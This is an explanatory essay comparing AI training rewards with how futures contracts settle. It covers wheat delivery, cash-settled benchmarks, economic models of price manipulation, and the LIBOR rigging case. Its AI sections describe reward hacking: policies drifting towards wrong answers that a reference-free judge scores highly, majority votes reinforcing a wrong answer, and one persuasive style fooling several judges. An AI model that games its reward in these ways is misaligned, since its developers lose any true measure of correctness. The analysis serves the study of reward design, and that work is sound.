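# Training AI on model judgments instead of ground truth, and what the settlement of financial contracts shows about it

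## How contracts are settled and how models are rewarded

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces answers, a procedure gives each answer a numerical score, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. For a language model, a system that writes text, the score can come from ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome, which doesn't depend on what any model judges it to be. Developers often have no ground truth, or cannot afford to collect it for every question. They then have a second model grade the answers, or have the first model answer the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct.

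Futures markets have faced a similar choice for decades. A futures contract is an agreement to trade a good on a later date at a price set today, and settlement determines what the contract finally pays. Some contracts settle when the good is delivered. Others pay out based on a published number, which people with a financial stake in it can sometimes move. Futures markets therefore provide evidence of what happens when a payment no longer reflects what it should measure. How much of that evidence applies to AI training depends on the details of how contracts are settled and how models are rewarded.

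### A wheat contract, from sale to delivery

The Chicago Board of Trade opened in 1848 as a wholesale grain market. Within a few decades its members were trading standardized contracts to deliver grain of a stated grade at a stated place one or more months later, as Beylin (2025) recounts in *Event Contracts Are a Step Too Far for Derivatives Regulation*. Beylin explains the contract with the example of a farmer and a bakery.

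In spring the farmer sells one December wheat contract at $6.00 a bushel, and the bakery buys it. The contract covers 5,000 bushels, so the price comes to $30,000, though the bakery does not pay that yet. Suppose wheat falls to $5.00 by December. The farmer earns $5,000 less on the harvest than at $6.00 but gains $5,000 on the contract. The bakery loses $5,000 on the contract but spends $5,000 less on grain. If wheat rises to $7.00 instead, the farmer loses on the contract and the bakery gains. Traders call this hedging, and it leaves both with a price of about $6.00 a bushel either way.

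CME Group, which now runs the Chicago exchange, publishes the contract's terms in its rulebook. Its *Chapter 14 Wheat Futures* lists the grades a seller may deliver, the extra 3 cents a bushel for the better ones, and the approved delivery locations. Wheat with more than 13.5% moisture cannot be delivered. Trading stops on the business day before the 15th of the delivery month. Anyone who still holds a contract at that point has two business days to settle by delivery, unless the two sides arrange a private exchange for a related position.

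At delivery, the seller owes a shipping certificate or a warehouse receipt, a document that entitles its holder to wheat from an approved warehouse. The buyer owes the full price. CME Group's *Understanding the Grain Delivery Process* describes a three-day process. On the first day, the seller announces that it intends to deliver, and the clearing house, which stands between the two sides, picks the buyer whose position has been open longest. The buyer and seller both receive notice on the second day. On the third, the buyer pays and the seller transfers the document.

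Few traders make or take delivery, but the possibility of doing so keeps the futures price close to the price of wheat as the contract expires. For example, in the last days of the December contract, wheat might sell for $6.00 a bushel near the delivery warehouses while the futures price is $6.30. A grain merchant could buy 5,000 bushels for $30,000, sell one futures contract at the same time, and then deliver the wheat for $31,500, making $1,500 before costs. If the futures price were $5.70 instead, the merchant could buy the contract, take delivery for $28,500, and sell the wheat for $30,000.

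Trades like the merchant's first one add buyers for grain and sellers of futures, which pushes the two prices together, and the reverse trade closes the opposite gap. Merchants stop when the remaining gap no longer covers the cost of handling, storage and finance. The meeting of the futures price and the grain price at expiry is called convergence. CME Group's *Futures Delivery & Load-Out Procedures* attributes it to delivery "or the threat of" delivery, and reports that typically 2% of positions or fewer end in delivery. CME Group (2025) counted 182 contracts delivered when its new spring wheat contract reached its first delivery date, after more than 460,000 had traded since April.

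A futures contract's price can diverge from the price of the good it is tied to. On July 1, 2008, the expiring Chicago wheat contract closed at $8.50 while wheat in Toledo sold for $7.18. *Solving the Commodity Markets' Non-Convergence Puzzle* (Adjemian, Garcia and colleagues, 2013) attributes the gap to buyers receiving a certificate, with its own storage fee, instead of actual grain.

### Cash settlement

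With cash settlement, no grain is delivered. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, defines cash settlement in its 2012 guidance to exchanges as a cash payment at expiration in place of physical delivery. The payment depends on a benchmark, the published price or rate used to calculate it.

Suppose the farmer and the bakery had used a cash-settled contract of the same size, again at $6.00 a bushel, and the benchmark on the last day was $6.40. The farmer would pay the bakery 40 cents on each of 5,000 bushels, or $2,000 in all. The bakery could then buy wheat from anyone at $6.40, for a net price of $6.00. This works as long as wheat actually costs $6.40. If it costs $6.20, the benchmark is 20 cents too high and the farmer overpays by $1,000, with no way to recover the money under the contract. The rules make the futures price meet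 the benchmark at expiry, but they don't ensure that the benchmark matches the price of grain.

There are good reasons to accept that risk. A fund or a small hedger can hold a cash-settled contract to the last day without arranging warehouse space, so CME Group's *Cash settlement vs. physical delivery* lists wider participation near expiry as an advantage of cash settlement. The benchmark for most cash-settled farm contracts comes from a price reporting agency, which combines data on sales, bids and offers with its own knowledge of the market.

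The exchange's smallest wheat contract, the Micro, is instead settled in cash at the final price of the standard contract, which is the volume-weighted average of trades in a short period on the day of expiry. The Micro's holders never receive a certificate, but their payment is still tied to real wheat because traders who hold the standard contract to the end must make or take delivery. An anchor is an arrangement like this one, which ties a benchmark or a reward to ground truth, either fully or on a sample.

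### One training step

In AI training, the trader's counterpart is the policy, the usual name for the model being trained. A policy assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and picks among them, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward.

A widely used recipe compares a policy's answers with one another. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a step in which the policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. Each answer receives a reward. The training program then computes, within each group of 16, how far an answer stands above or below its siblings:

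advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The program slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It caps the size of each adjustment and applies a small penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. Then it draws new questions and repeats the process. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps for the first of its two models. If all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

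The truth affects the policy update only through the reward. With different rewards, the same update rule would produce a different policy.

### Three rewards for the same sum

Three children draw pictures: Randy draws 5, Peter 3 more than Randy, and Quincy 20 more than Peter. How many pictures is that in all? The question comes from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and it turned up in training runs by Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. The right answer is 5 + 8 + 28 = 41. The policy worked out the 8 and the 28 correctly, set up the correct sum, and wrote 31. (Forgetting to carry the 1 gives exactly that.)

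This is easy to score with an exact check, which is a program, proof checker or reference answer that decides whether an output is correct. Here the check extracts the final number, compares it with 41, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the check runs the program against prepared tests. Exact checks are rare beyond tasks like these. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment as areas where practitioners use learned rewards because they have no checker.

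A judge is a model whose verdict on an answer serves as its score or reward. Wang's judge was given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct, yes or no. The reward was based on how strongly the judge leaned towards "Yes", rescaled to between 0 and 1. The judge had nearly five times as many parameters as the policy, and it gave the answer 31 a reward of 0.82, enough to count as accepted. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge that sees a candidate answer but no reference scores plausibility, not correctness. The reward models that DeepSeek trained on examples of better and worse replies are also judges. DeepSeek used them for general requests and kept exact checks for mathematics, code and logic.

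The third source is a majority-vote reward, which favors answers that match the most frequent answer among the policy's own samples. It needs neither a reference answer nor a second model. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) implements it in a few lines of code that extract the final answers, count them, and assign a reward of 1 to each output that matches the most frequent answer and 0 to the rest. The method assumes that this answer can replace a reference answer if the model gives the correct answer more often than any one wrong answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), groups this reward with other signals that a model derives from itself, such as its confidence in its own answers.

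In this example, the policy answers the picture question eight times, giving 41 three times, 31 four times and 28 once. Only the judge's score of 0.82 for 31 comes from Wang; the mix of answers and the other two judge scores are made up. Each cell shows the reward, then the resulting advantage.

| Final answer | Samples | Exact check | Judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (correct) | 3 | 1 → +1.29 | 0.90 → +0.56 | 0 → −1.00 |
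| 31 | 4 | 0 → −0.77 | 0.82 → +0.24 | 1 → +1.00 |
| 28 | 1 | 0 → −0.77 | 0.10 → −2.62 | 0 → −1.00 |

The exact check moves the policy towards 41 and away from everything else. The vote moves it towards 31 instead, and penalises the three correct answers as much as the stray 28. The judge scores 41 above 31, but 31 still scores above the group average, so the update makes both answers more likely. The reward gap is the score from the reward source minus the score that ground truth would give. For 31, it is 0.82 under the judge and 1 under the vote.

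If five of the eight answers had been 41, the vote and the exact check would have given identical rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a formula showing that the two updates differ only through questions whose majority answer is wrong. In the first training batch for one of the paper's models, 76 of the 256 questions had a wrong majority answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the correct answer can lose the vote because of a systematic bias, especially on hard reasoning tasks.

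A wrong winner can also reinforce itself. Rewarding 31 makes it more common and so more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop as the characteristic failure of the method. The loop is less direct than this one question suggests, because each update combines many questions. Wilson and colleagues calculate that at practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. The rest comes from the other questions in the batch, so a lot depends on whether their errors push the same way.

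### The two sides together

The comparison pairs four parts of a market with four parts of a training run.

| In the market | In training | What the pair has in common |
|---|---|---|
| Futures contract | Reward | Turns a result into a payment or score |
| Benchmark | Judge | Supplies a number in place of the real thing |
| Trader | Policy | Its behavior can move the number, and it gains when the number moves the right way |
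| Physical delivery | Exact check | Ties the payment to actual grain or to a correct answer |

The last pair also shares a weakness. The buyer of wheat receives a certificate, and an exact check on arithmetic covers only the final number, so a policy that reaches the correct answer of 41 through faulty steps gets the full reward. Majority vote has no row of its own, but it most closely resembles a benchmark based on reports from firms with a stake in the result, as the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR was.

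The lessons of contract settlement apply to model training only if someone or something gains from moving the number in both cases. In a cash-settled market, a trader who has bought 200 contracts of 5,000 bushels each makes $10,000 for every cent per bushel that the benchmark rises, whatever happens to the price of wheat itself. The CFTC warns in its guidance that this gives traders an incentive to influence the data behind a settlement price. A policy doesn't need to intend to raise its score, as a trader presumably would, because the update raises the probability of any output that scored above average, even if it contains a careless calculation.

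Moving the benchmark also has to be cheap. If our trader can lift it 5 cents by overpaying 20 cents a bushel for 50,000 bushels, the push costs $10,000 and earns $50,000. It would cost far more in a busy market, which is why the CFTC singles out benchmarks that rest on very few transactions or informants. Economists have modeled when such manipulation pays. The equivalent in training is how far the policy must change before wrong answers start to pass. Wang measured something close to this before training began, with each judge's threshold set to accept 80% of correct answers. The best judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. In the worst pairing of judge and policy, 55% of wrong answers passed, so the policy would hardly have to change.

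The gain must also survive any later check. Physical delivery is such a check. If a trader simply bids the futures price up to $6.50 when wheat is worth $6.00, the sellers deliver, and the trader has overpaid by 50 cents a bushel. Delivery protects less well against someone who also controls the grain or the warehouses, which is why the CFTC asks exchanges to look at who owns the delivery facilities. Traders can anticipate delivery and adjust beforehand, but in the training step above, a check changes the policy only if its result enters the reward. Wang had the reference answers and used them to measure accuracy, but they didn't affect the reward in the runs with a judge, so the 31 kept its 0.82.

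## Economic models of when a settlement price can be moved

A trader can overpay for wheat to raise a benchmark price. Economists have worked out how much buying is most profitable, when doing so is profitable at all, and which benchmarks are expensive to move. The simplest model takes a few lines of algebra.

### The profit from one push

Suppose a trader has bought N cash-settled contracts, each on one unit of some good. The benchmark is the spot price (the price for immediate purchase) during a short window on the last day. Each unit the trader buys in that window raises the spot price by L dollars. Buying q units therefore raises the benchmark by Lq and the total payment on the contracts by NLq.

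The trader overpays for those units. The first costs almost nothing extra and the last costs Lq extra, so the overpayment is Lq/2 on average and Lq²/2 in total. After the window the price falls back, and the trader sells the units at the old level. That leaves

profit = NLq − Lq²/2

Each additional unit the trader buys adds NL to the contract payment and about Lq to the overpayment, so buying more is profitable until q = N. The profit is then LN²/2. With 1,000 contracts and L at one cent, the trader buys 1,000 units and raises the price by $10. The trader gains $10,000 on the contracts and loses $5,000 on the units, for a profit of $5,000.

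Profit grows with the square of the position. A trader with 2,000 contracts would make $20,000, but a position limit of 500 contracts would cut the profit to $1,250. An expected fine of $2,000 would deter only traders with fewer than about 630 contracts.

Averaging the price over a longer period also helps. Suppose the exchange averages six windows and the price falls back after each one. A unit bought in a single window then lifts the benchmark by L/6. The most profitable purchase in that window is about 167 units, which earns about $139. The trader can also buy 167 units in every window, 1,000 in all, which lifts the benchmark by $1.67 and earns about $833. Because the trader can spread purchases across all six windows, averaging cuts the profit by a factor of six rather than thirty-six.

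The result assumes that each unit moves the price by the same amount, nobody trades against the push, storing the goods costs nothing, and the price falls back between windows. If the price stayed up until the last window, a purchase in the first would lift all six, and the profit would be $5,000 again. The result also depends on how the market sets its price. In an auction where every unit sells at the final price, the overpayment doubles to Lq², the best push is 500 units, and the profit is $2,500.

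### Where the contracts come from

The calculation also assumes that the trader already holds the contracts. If buying them had pushed up the contract price, the sellers would have received much of the later gain. *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, working paper 1990, journal article 1992) showed how a trader can avoid this problem.

The model has two periods. Traders buy and sell futures in period one. In period two they trade the good itself, and its spot price determines the cash payment on the futures. The manipulator has no private information about what the good is worth but still expects to make money.

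*The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) explains how a manipulator can build a futures position when trades have little effect on prices, then trade in the spot market when they have a large effect. In period one, nobody has private information about the good, so a large futures order reveals nothing about its value and barely moves the price. By period two, some traders have private information. The dealers who quote spot prices cannot tell these traders from a manipulator, so they raise the price after any large purchase. Dealers also can't predict whether the manipulator will try to push the price up or down, because the manipulator chooses at random between buying and selling futures.

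Corners are impossible in this model. In a corner, a buyer of futures demands more of the good than sellers can easily find, and the sellers have to buy their way out of the contracts at the buyer's price. Sellers of a cash-settled contract owe only money, so a buyer can't trap them this way. Kumar and Seppi argue that traders can still profit by distorting the price.

They also studied what happens when many traders try to manipulate the price. As the number of manipulators grows, profits from manipulation fall towards zero, but the effect on market liquidity (roughly, how easily others can trade without moving the price) remains. A market may therefore have a good deal of manipulation even if nobody earns much from it.

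The price impact in this model is permanent, unlike in the calculation above, because dealers treat the manipulator's trades as news. Both permanent and temporary impacts seem possible. Pirrong points to the CFTC's case against the trading firm Optiver, in which gasoline prices moved with the firm's trades on most of the days in question and stayed at their new levels long after trading ended.

### Delivery is not a cure, and neither is cash

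People have often proposed cash settlement as a remedy for manipulation because it rules out the classic corner. The economist Allen Paul argued in 1985, as Pirrong's survey recounts, that manipulation can still be profitable. If a buyer could profit from a delivery contract by taking delivery of a certain quantity of corn in Chicago, the same buyer could profit from a contract that pays cash based on the Chicago corn price. Buying the same quantity in the Chicago market would move the price by the same amount and yield the same profit.

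Pirrong (2001), in *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts*, showed that for any cash-settled contract, an exchange can design a delivery contract that is harder for a large buyer to corner. This is because delivery contracts often let the seller choose where to deliver.

Suppose sellers may deliver wheat in Chicago or Toledo, and nobody ships grain between the two. Suppose also that each extra 1,000 bushels bought raises the price by 1 cent in Chicago, the larger market, and by 4 cents in Toledo. A large buyer demands 10,000 extra bushels. To keep their costs down, the sellers buy 8,000 in Chicago and 2,000 in Toledo, and the price rises by 8 cents in both places.

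Now suppose the contract pays cash on the plain average of the two prices. The buyer can purchase all 10,000 bushels in Toledo, which raises the price there by 40 cents. The Chicago price doesn't change, so the average rises by 20 cents.

The advantage is reversed for a large seller of futures who wants the price to fall. Under delivery, this seller can lower the futures price by dumping grain in Toledo, because the futures price follows the price at the cheapest place to deliver.

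| Contract | Large buyer takes 10,000 bushels | Large seller dumps 10,000 bushels |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, seller chooses the city | +8 cents | −40 cents |
| Cash, plain average of both cities | +20 cents | −20 cents |

Pirrong concluded that neither kind of settlement is better in every market, because the choice depends on whether supply and demand conditions favor manipulation by buyers or by sellers. Manipulation by large buyers has been more common in goods that keep well. The few recorded cases of manipulation by large sellers involved goods that are costly to store, such as onions and potatoes.

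Weighting the average by the depth of each market would change the results in the table. If the benchmark gave Chicago four times the weight of Toledo, 10,000 bushels would move it by 8 cents wherever the trader bought or sold them. In this example, the weighted benchmark withstands the large buyer as well as delivery does, and withstands the large seller much better. But someone has to know in advance how deep each market is and keep the weights up to date. Delivery doesn't need weights, because sellers are paying for the grain and look for the cheapest themselves.

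The two methods also differ in what happens afterwards. A corner draws grain into the delivery city, and the buyer who took it has to sell it there, often below the old price. Traders call this "burying the corpse." A corner is therefore riskier than the $5,000 calculation suggests, because that calculation was based on selling at the old price. A corner is easier in a busy futures market, where a large position is harder to notice, while a push on a cash benchmark is easier where the spot market is thin.

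Some economists think the difference between the two methods is smaller than this. Kyle (2007), in *Cash Settlement, Price Manipulation, and the Modigliani-Miller Theorem*, a preliminary draft, argued that cash settlement and delivery are equivalent if anyone can place an order that is certain to trade at exactly the settlement price. Say a cash-settled contract costs 99 and an otherwise identical delivery contract sells for 101. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences, buys the first, sells the second, and orders one unit of the good at the settlement price. If that price is 150, the arbitrageur gains 51 on the cash-settled contract, loses 49 on the delivery contract, and delivers the unit bought at 150. The profit is 2, as it would be at any other settlement price.

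Kyle thought that overlooking this had confused the literature, but Pirrong's survey rejects that criticism. They may disagree partly because they compare different contracts. Kyle's two contracts differ only in how they settle, as Paul's did, while Pirrong's result depends on sellers being able to choose where to deliver.

Cash settlement and delivery also stop being exactly equivalent when a trader has to sell off the goods. Barucci, Lan and Marazzina (2026), in *Pricing and Hedging Financial Derivatives in Merger&Acquisition Deals with Price Impact*, modeled a broker who promises a client either a block of shares or its cash value on a set date. The broker buys shares beforehand to hedge against a rise in their price. Under delivery, the broker needs those shares at the end, but under cash settlement the broker must sell them all on the final day, and the aims of hedging and selling conflict.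 They found the cash version more expensive and more open to manipulation by the broker.

### When contracts outgrow the market beneath them

Contract markets are often much larger than the spot markets that settle them. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives the example of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel. The benchmark price is based on weekly trades of about 1.4 million MMBtu, a standard unit for gas, while the open contracts that settle on it cover more than 75 million MMBtu for many delivery months.

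That looks alarming if the best push always equals the number of contracts, as it did in the first calculation. There, a deeper spot market made each unit less effective at moving the price but cheaper by the same proportion, so the trader bought just as many. Real traders also have to store what they buy, or tie up money in it. Suppose each additional unit is worth S dollars less to the trader than the one before. The best push becomes

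q = N × L ÷ (L + S)

With L still at 1 cent and S at 9 cents, the trader buys 100 units instead of 1,000. The price rises by $1, and the profit falls from $5,000 to $500. As more competitors join the spot market, L shrinks while S stays the same, so the trader moves the price less.

Zhang develops this idea in an auction with n identical spot traders, each of whom may also hold contracts. In equilibrium, one extra contract leads a trader to bid for 1/(n − 1) more units of the good. That is half a unit with three traders, a tenth with eleven, and a hundredth with 101. The settlement price then differs from the good's true value by a random amount whose variance is

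σ² ÷ (n(n − 2)²κ²)

where σ² is the variance of each trader's contract position and κ is each trader's capacity to store the good. Take a market with five traders and divide the same total storage among twenty. The variance falls to a ninth, even though each of the twenty holds as many contracts as each of the five did.

So a contract market can safely outgrow its spot market if the spot market is competitive, and how far depends on the largest trader. An earlier version of the paper, Zhang (2018), measured this with a "capacity share," which is how strongly one trader's demand responds to price, divided by the response of the whole market. A trader with a share of one tenth buys about a tenth of a unit extra for each contract. Using CFTC data on large traders, Zhang estimated that the largest share ranged from about a tenth to a third across markets. At the low end, contract volume could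 be about ten times the underlying volume before manipulation distorted the benchmark much. At the high end, manipulation could be a problem even if contract volume barely exceeded the underlying volume.

Zhang (2018) also applied the model to two benchmarks. For the London gold auction, contracts worth five to ten times the gold traded would add noise equal to only about 4–15% of the normal variance of price changes between auctions. The VIX is an index of expected stock market volatility that Chicago's options exchange calculates from option prices. For this index, the model predicted manipulation noise with about 22 times the variance of the true changes in volatility that the index reflects. These figures are predictions from estimated demand, not measurements of actual manipulation. They assume that traders act alone, and Zhang notes that traders who colluded would manipulate more, since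 each one's purchases also benefit the others.

Manipulation can leave the manipulators worse off. Each spot trader gains on average from moving the price, but also bears the risk created by the other traders' manipulation. In some versions of Zhang's model, a limit on contract positions makes everyone better off, including the traders it restricts.

### How to weight the trades

A benchmark administrator usually can't change how many traders there are, but can choose how to combine their prices. Suppose there are two honest trades of 500 bushels each at $6.00, and a manipulator buys 100 bushels at $6.60. Counting every trade equally gives an average of $6.20, while weighting the trades by volume gives about $6.05.

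The manipulator could also split the 100 bushels into ten trades of 10. The overpayment is still $60, but the equal-weighted average rises to $6.50 while the volume-weighted average stays at $6.05. The volume-weighted average is also unchanged if two partners split the 100 bushels between them at the same price.

*Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) formalizes this intuition by proving that, if the administrator can't detect or deter splitting, the volume-weighted average is the best benchmark among those that are unbiased and linear in prices. The published version (2021) also identifies the only linear benchmark that withstands a certain form of collusion, and presents the analysis as a foundation for volume weighting.

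The best weights are different when traders splitting their trades isn't a concern. Duffie and Dworczak explain in the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) that very small trades should then count for almost nothing, because manipulating the price of a small trade costs little. Weight should rise with trade size and then level off, so that a bank with a very large contract position can't dominate the benchmark with one huge trade.

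Their model also implies that an administrator should tolerate some manipulation, because weights that removed every incentive to manipulate would make poor use of the honest trades and make the benchmark less accurate overall.

Jarrow and Li (2022), however, found that volume weighting encourages manipulation by a large trader, while equal weighting discourages it. In the wheat example, if the manipulator buys 1,000 bushels at $6.60 in a single trade, the volume-weighted average rises to $6.30, while the equal-weighted average is still $6.20. Volume weighting protects against someone who splits trades but is weaker against someone who can afford a big one. Zhang proposes weights based on how liquid and competitive each part of the market is, which may not match its volume. The four-to-one weights for Chicago and Toledo followed the same logic.

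### Mean, median or something in between

Administrators can also drop extreme prices. LIBOR and the main currency benchmarks used averages, while many price feeds in decentralized finance, where programs on a blockchain handle loans and trades, use the median. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026) explains this difference by the cost of distorting a price.

In the model, a manipulator pays two kinds of cost. The variable cost grows with the size of each distortion. For example, a trader may have to buy more to move a price further. The fixed cost applies to every price the manipulator changes, however small the change. On a blockchain, the fixed cost can be a payment to have a trade processed at the right moment. The best benchmark is the one that costs the most to move by a given amount.

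Suppose a benchmark combines 100 equal prices, and someone wants to raise it by $1. The table gives the lowest cost of raising it for three types of benchmark. The trimmed mean here drops the 25 highest and 25 lowest prices and averages the rest.

| Cost of moving one price by x dollars | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² dollars | $100 | $75 | $51 |
| $12, whatever x is | $12 | $312 | $600 |
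| $12 plus x² dollars | $693 | $800 | $663 |

When distorting a price by x costs x², large distortions are disproportionately expensive, so the cheapest way to raise the mean by $1 is to raise all 100 prices by $1. Raising the median by $1 requires the same change to only 51 prices. When distorting a price costs a flat $12, whatever the size of the change, the manipulator can raise the mean by $1 by raising a single price by $100. The median is then the hardest to move because the manipulator must still change 51 prices.

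With both costs, the trimmed mean does best. Hernando-Veciana derives how much to trim when all the honest prices are equal and the fixed cost is large enough. To resist a push of Δ, the share to drop at each end is

½ × (1 − marginal cost of moving a price by 2Δ ÷ average cost per dollar of moving it by 2Δ)

In the last row, Δ is $1. Moving a price by $2 has a marginal cost of $4 per dollar and a total cost of $16, or an average of $8 per dollar. The formula gives ½ × (1 − 4/8), or 25% trimmed from each end. A higher fixed cost would require more trimming and bring the benchmark closer to a median.

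The administrator should give less weight to prices that are cheaper to distort. If manipulation has only variable costs, each price's weight should rise with the cost of moving that price slightly further. If it has only fixed costs, the weight should rise with the cost of moving the price at all.

How well an average price resists manipulation also depends on the size of the push. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, by Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, models automated market makers, which are programs that trade from a pool of two assets and set the price by the ratio between them. In these models, doubling the price costs an attacker about 12% of the money side of the pool, or roughly $121,000 if that side holds $1 million. Each further increase of the same size costs more than the last until the price has tripled, and less after that. An attacker who wants a small change in an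 average of several pools therefore spreads the push across them, but one who wants a large change may do better to concentrate it. As a result, averages weighted by pool size resist small pushes better than medians do, but become more fragile under large ones.

### What carries over to a trained model

Other models concern how much a decision should depend on data that people can distort. Hernando-Veciana cites Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, who argue that a decision maker should commit to relying on such data less than their accuracy alone would justify. People then have less reason to distort the data. In the first example of this section, a contract that paid out on only half of any change in the benchmark would cut the most profitable push to 500 units and the profit to $1,250. But it would protect an honest hedger against only half of a price change.

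Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart study the same problem in machine learning. In their model, a statistician fits a prediction rule to unaltered data, and people later alter their own data, at a cost, to get a more favorable prediction.

To rely less on a judge, a developer would have to mix in a different reward or strengthen the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. Halving the reward would not work in the training recipe described earlier, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the change.

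A policy meets some of the assumptions in these models, since its own output can move its score. A judge without a reference answer is in much the same position as Kumar and Seppi's dealers, who couldn't tell a manipulator from a trader with real information. Wang's judge, for example, accepted the wrong total of 31.

The trader in the first calculation lost $5,000 on the goods, and storage would have reduced the profit further, but a policy loses nothing when it gives a wrong answer that the judge accepts. The closest equivalent to the trader's loss is the drift penalty, which applies to any change in the policy's behavior, including an improvement. There is also no one who profits by betting against an answer with too high a score, as an arbitrageur would against a mispriced contract.

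Competition doesn't help in training the way it does in Zhang's model either. There, some spot traders hold contracts that gain from a higher price and others hold contracts that gain from a lower one, so they push in opposite directions and produce noise around the true value. But a policy is rewarded for a higher score on every answer, so if the judge has a consistent weakness, training pushes the policy towards it across questions and the errors don't cancel.

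A trader can calculate the best push and make it at once, but training can only reinforce answers that the policy has already produced. It can't reinforce an answer with an undeserved score until the policy samples one. Once training reinforces such an answer, the change stays in the policy's parameters, whereas the spot price in the first example fell back after the window closed.

The argument for the median needs the most care when applied to AI training. In Hernando-Veciana's model, the manipulator pays separately to move each price, so moving half of them is expensive. But a policy that learns one persuasive way of presenting a wrong answer can use it on thousands of questions without further training. The same style may also work on several judges, and taking the median of their scores helps only if what persuades one judge often fails to persuade the others.

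## Case histories of benchmarks and deliveries that failed

The banks that set LIBOR, once the most widely used interest-rate benchmark in the world, could move it just by submitting a different number, whereas manipulators in economic models have to buy or sell something to move a price. Because LIBOR was based on opinions, its history is relevant to any reward that comes from a model's judgment. Delivery has also failed to tie contract prices to the price of the underlying goods. In the grain markets of 2005–2010, buyers received a document that was worth more than the grain it represented. In 1989, a single company held most of the soybeans that other traders needed for delivery.

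### The question the banks answered

A group of London banks introduced LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, in 1969 to attract foreign borrowers such as the Shah of Iran (Duffie and Stein, 2015, *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*). By 1984 it was an official benchmark of the British Bankers' Association, a trade body. If a company borrowed at 2 percentage points above LIBOR, its interest payments would rise and fall with the benchmark.

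Leggatt (2025), in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, gave the UK Supreme Court's reasons for quashing the convictions of two traders. The judgment describes in detail the procedure the traders had tried to influence.

Every business day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable amount from other banks just before 11 a.m. It gave a separate estimate for each length of loan, from overnight to 12 months, and had ten minutes to enter its figures. The rules prohibited it from referring to the other banks' answers.

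The question was hypothetical, since the bank usually hadn't borrowed on those terms that morning. The employee who entered the figure, known as the submitter, might look at the bank's recent loans, prices in related markets, or brokers' guesses about where LIBOR would end up. Even on days when nobody was offering loans, the submitter had to give a figure to at least two decimal places. An AI judge that grades an answer without a reference answer has much the same task.

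### Sixteen answers and one rate

The panels for the dollar, sterling and the yen each had 16 banks. The association's agent ranked their answers, dropped the four highest and the four lowest, and averaged the middle eight.

Suppose the honest answers run from 4.20% to 4.35% in steps of one basis point, or a hundredth of a percentage point. The table shows what happens when banks shade their answers.

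| Case | Four lowest | Middle eight | Four highest | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4.20–4.23 | 4.24–4.31 | 4.32–4.35 | 4.275 |
| One bank enters 4.40 instead of 4.24 | 4.20–4.23 | 4.25–4.32 | 4.33–4.35, 4.40 | 4.285 |
| A second enters 4.40 instead of 4.25 | 4.20–4.23 | 4.26–4.33 | 4.34, 4.35, 4.40, 4.40 | 4.295 |
| All 16 enter 0.10 less | 4.10–4.13 | 4.14–4.21 | 4.22–4.25 | 4.175 |

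In the second row, the 4.40 is one of the four highest answers, so it is left out of the average. LIBOR still rises, because the 4.40 pushes 4.32 out of the top four and into the middle eight, where it replaces 4.24.

Entering 5.40 would have had the same effect as entering 4.40, because trimming limits how far one bank can move the rate. Here the limit is one basis point, an eighth of the gap between the 4.32 that enters the average and the 4.24 that leaves it. A bank whose honest answer is already among the four highest can't raise the rate at all. But a second bank can add another basis point, as the third row shows, and so could a third.

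Leggatt gives a real example from November 2005. Matthew Connolly supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York. He told the bank's submitter in London that the traders would prefer a higher one-month rate, because they were due to receive payments on about $15 billion. The submitter had expected to enter 4.29% but entered 4.295%. The other seven answers in the middle eight were all 4.29%, so LIBOR came out at 4.29063% instead of 4.29%.

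On $15 billion for one month, that difference is worth about $7,800, which the bank could get without buying anything. A full basis point would have been worth $125,000.

### Two reasons to shade an answer

Besides the false answers from traders like Connolly, some came from banks that worried about looking weak during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. LIBOR's administrators published each bank's answer under its name, and a bank that reported a high borrowing cost signaled that lenders distrusted it. Some banks therefore reported less than they were paying, which became known as lowballing. Duffie and Stein write that the banks' answers were unrealistically close together, which helped lead journalists to the story in 2008. Later research found that LIBOR had been persistently lower than the banks' actual borrowing costs.

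Trimming doesn't protect against lowballing. If all 16 banks take 0.10 off their answers, as in the last row of the table, LIBOR falls by 0.10 and the spread between the answers stays the same. A shared error like this doesn't average out, because it pushes every answer in the same direction. A majority-vote reward has the same weakness when a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples.

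The other motive was profit on contracts that paid out on LIBOR. Manipulation for profit left fewer traces, because a bank might gain from a high rate one day and a low one the next. In February 2006, a Barclays trader in New York wanted the three-month rate kept low for three more settings. After that, the trader wrote, the submitter "has to go crazy with raising 3M Libor."

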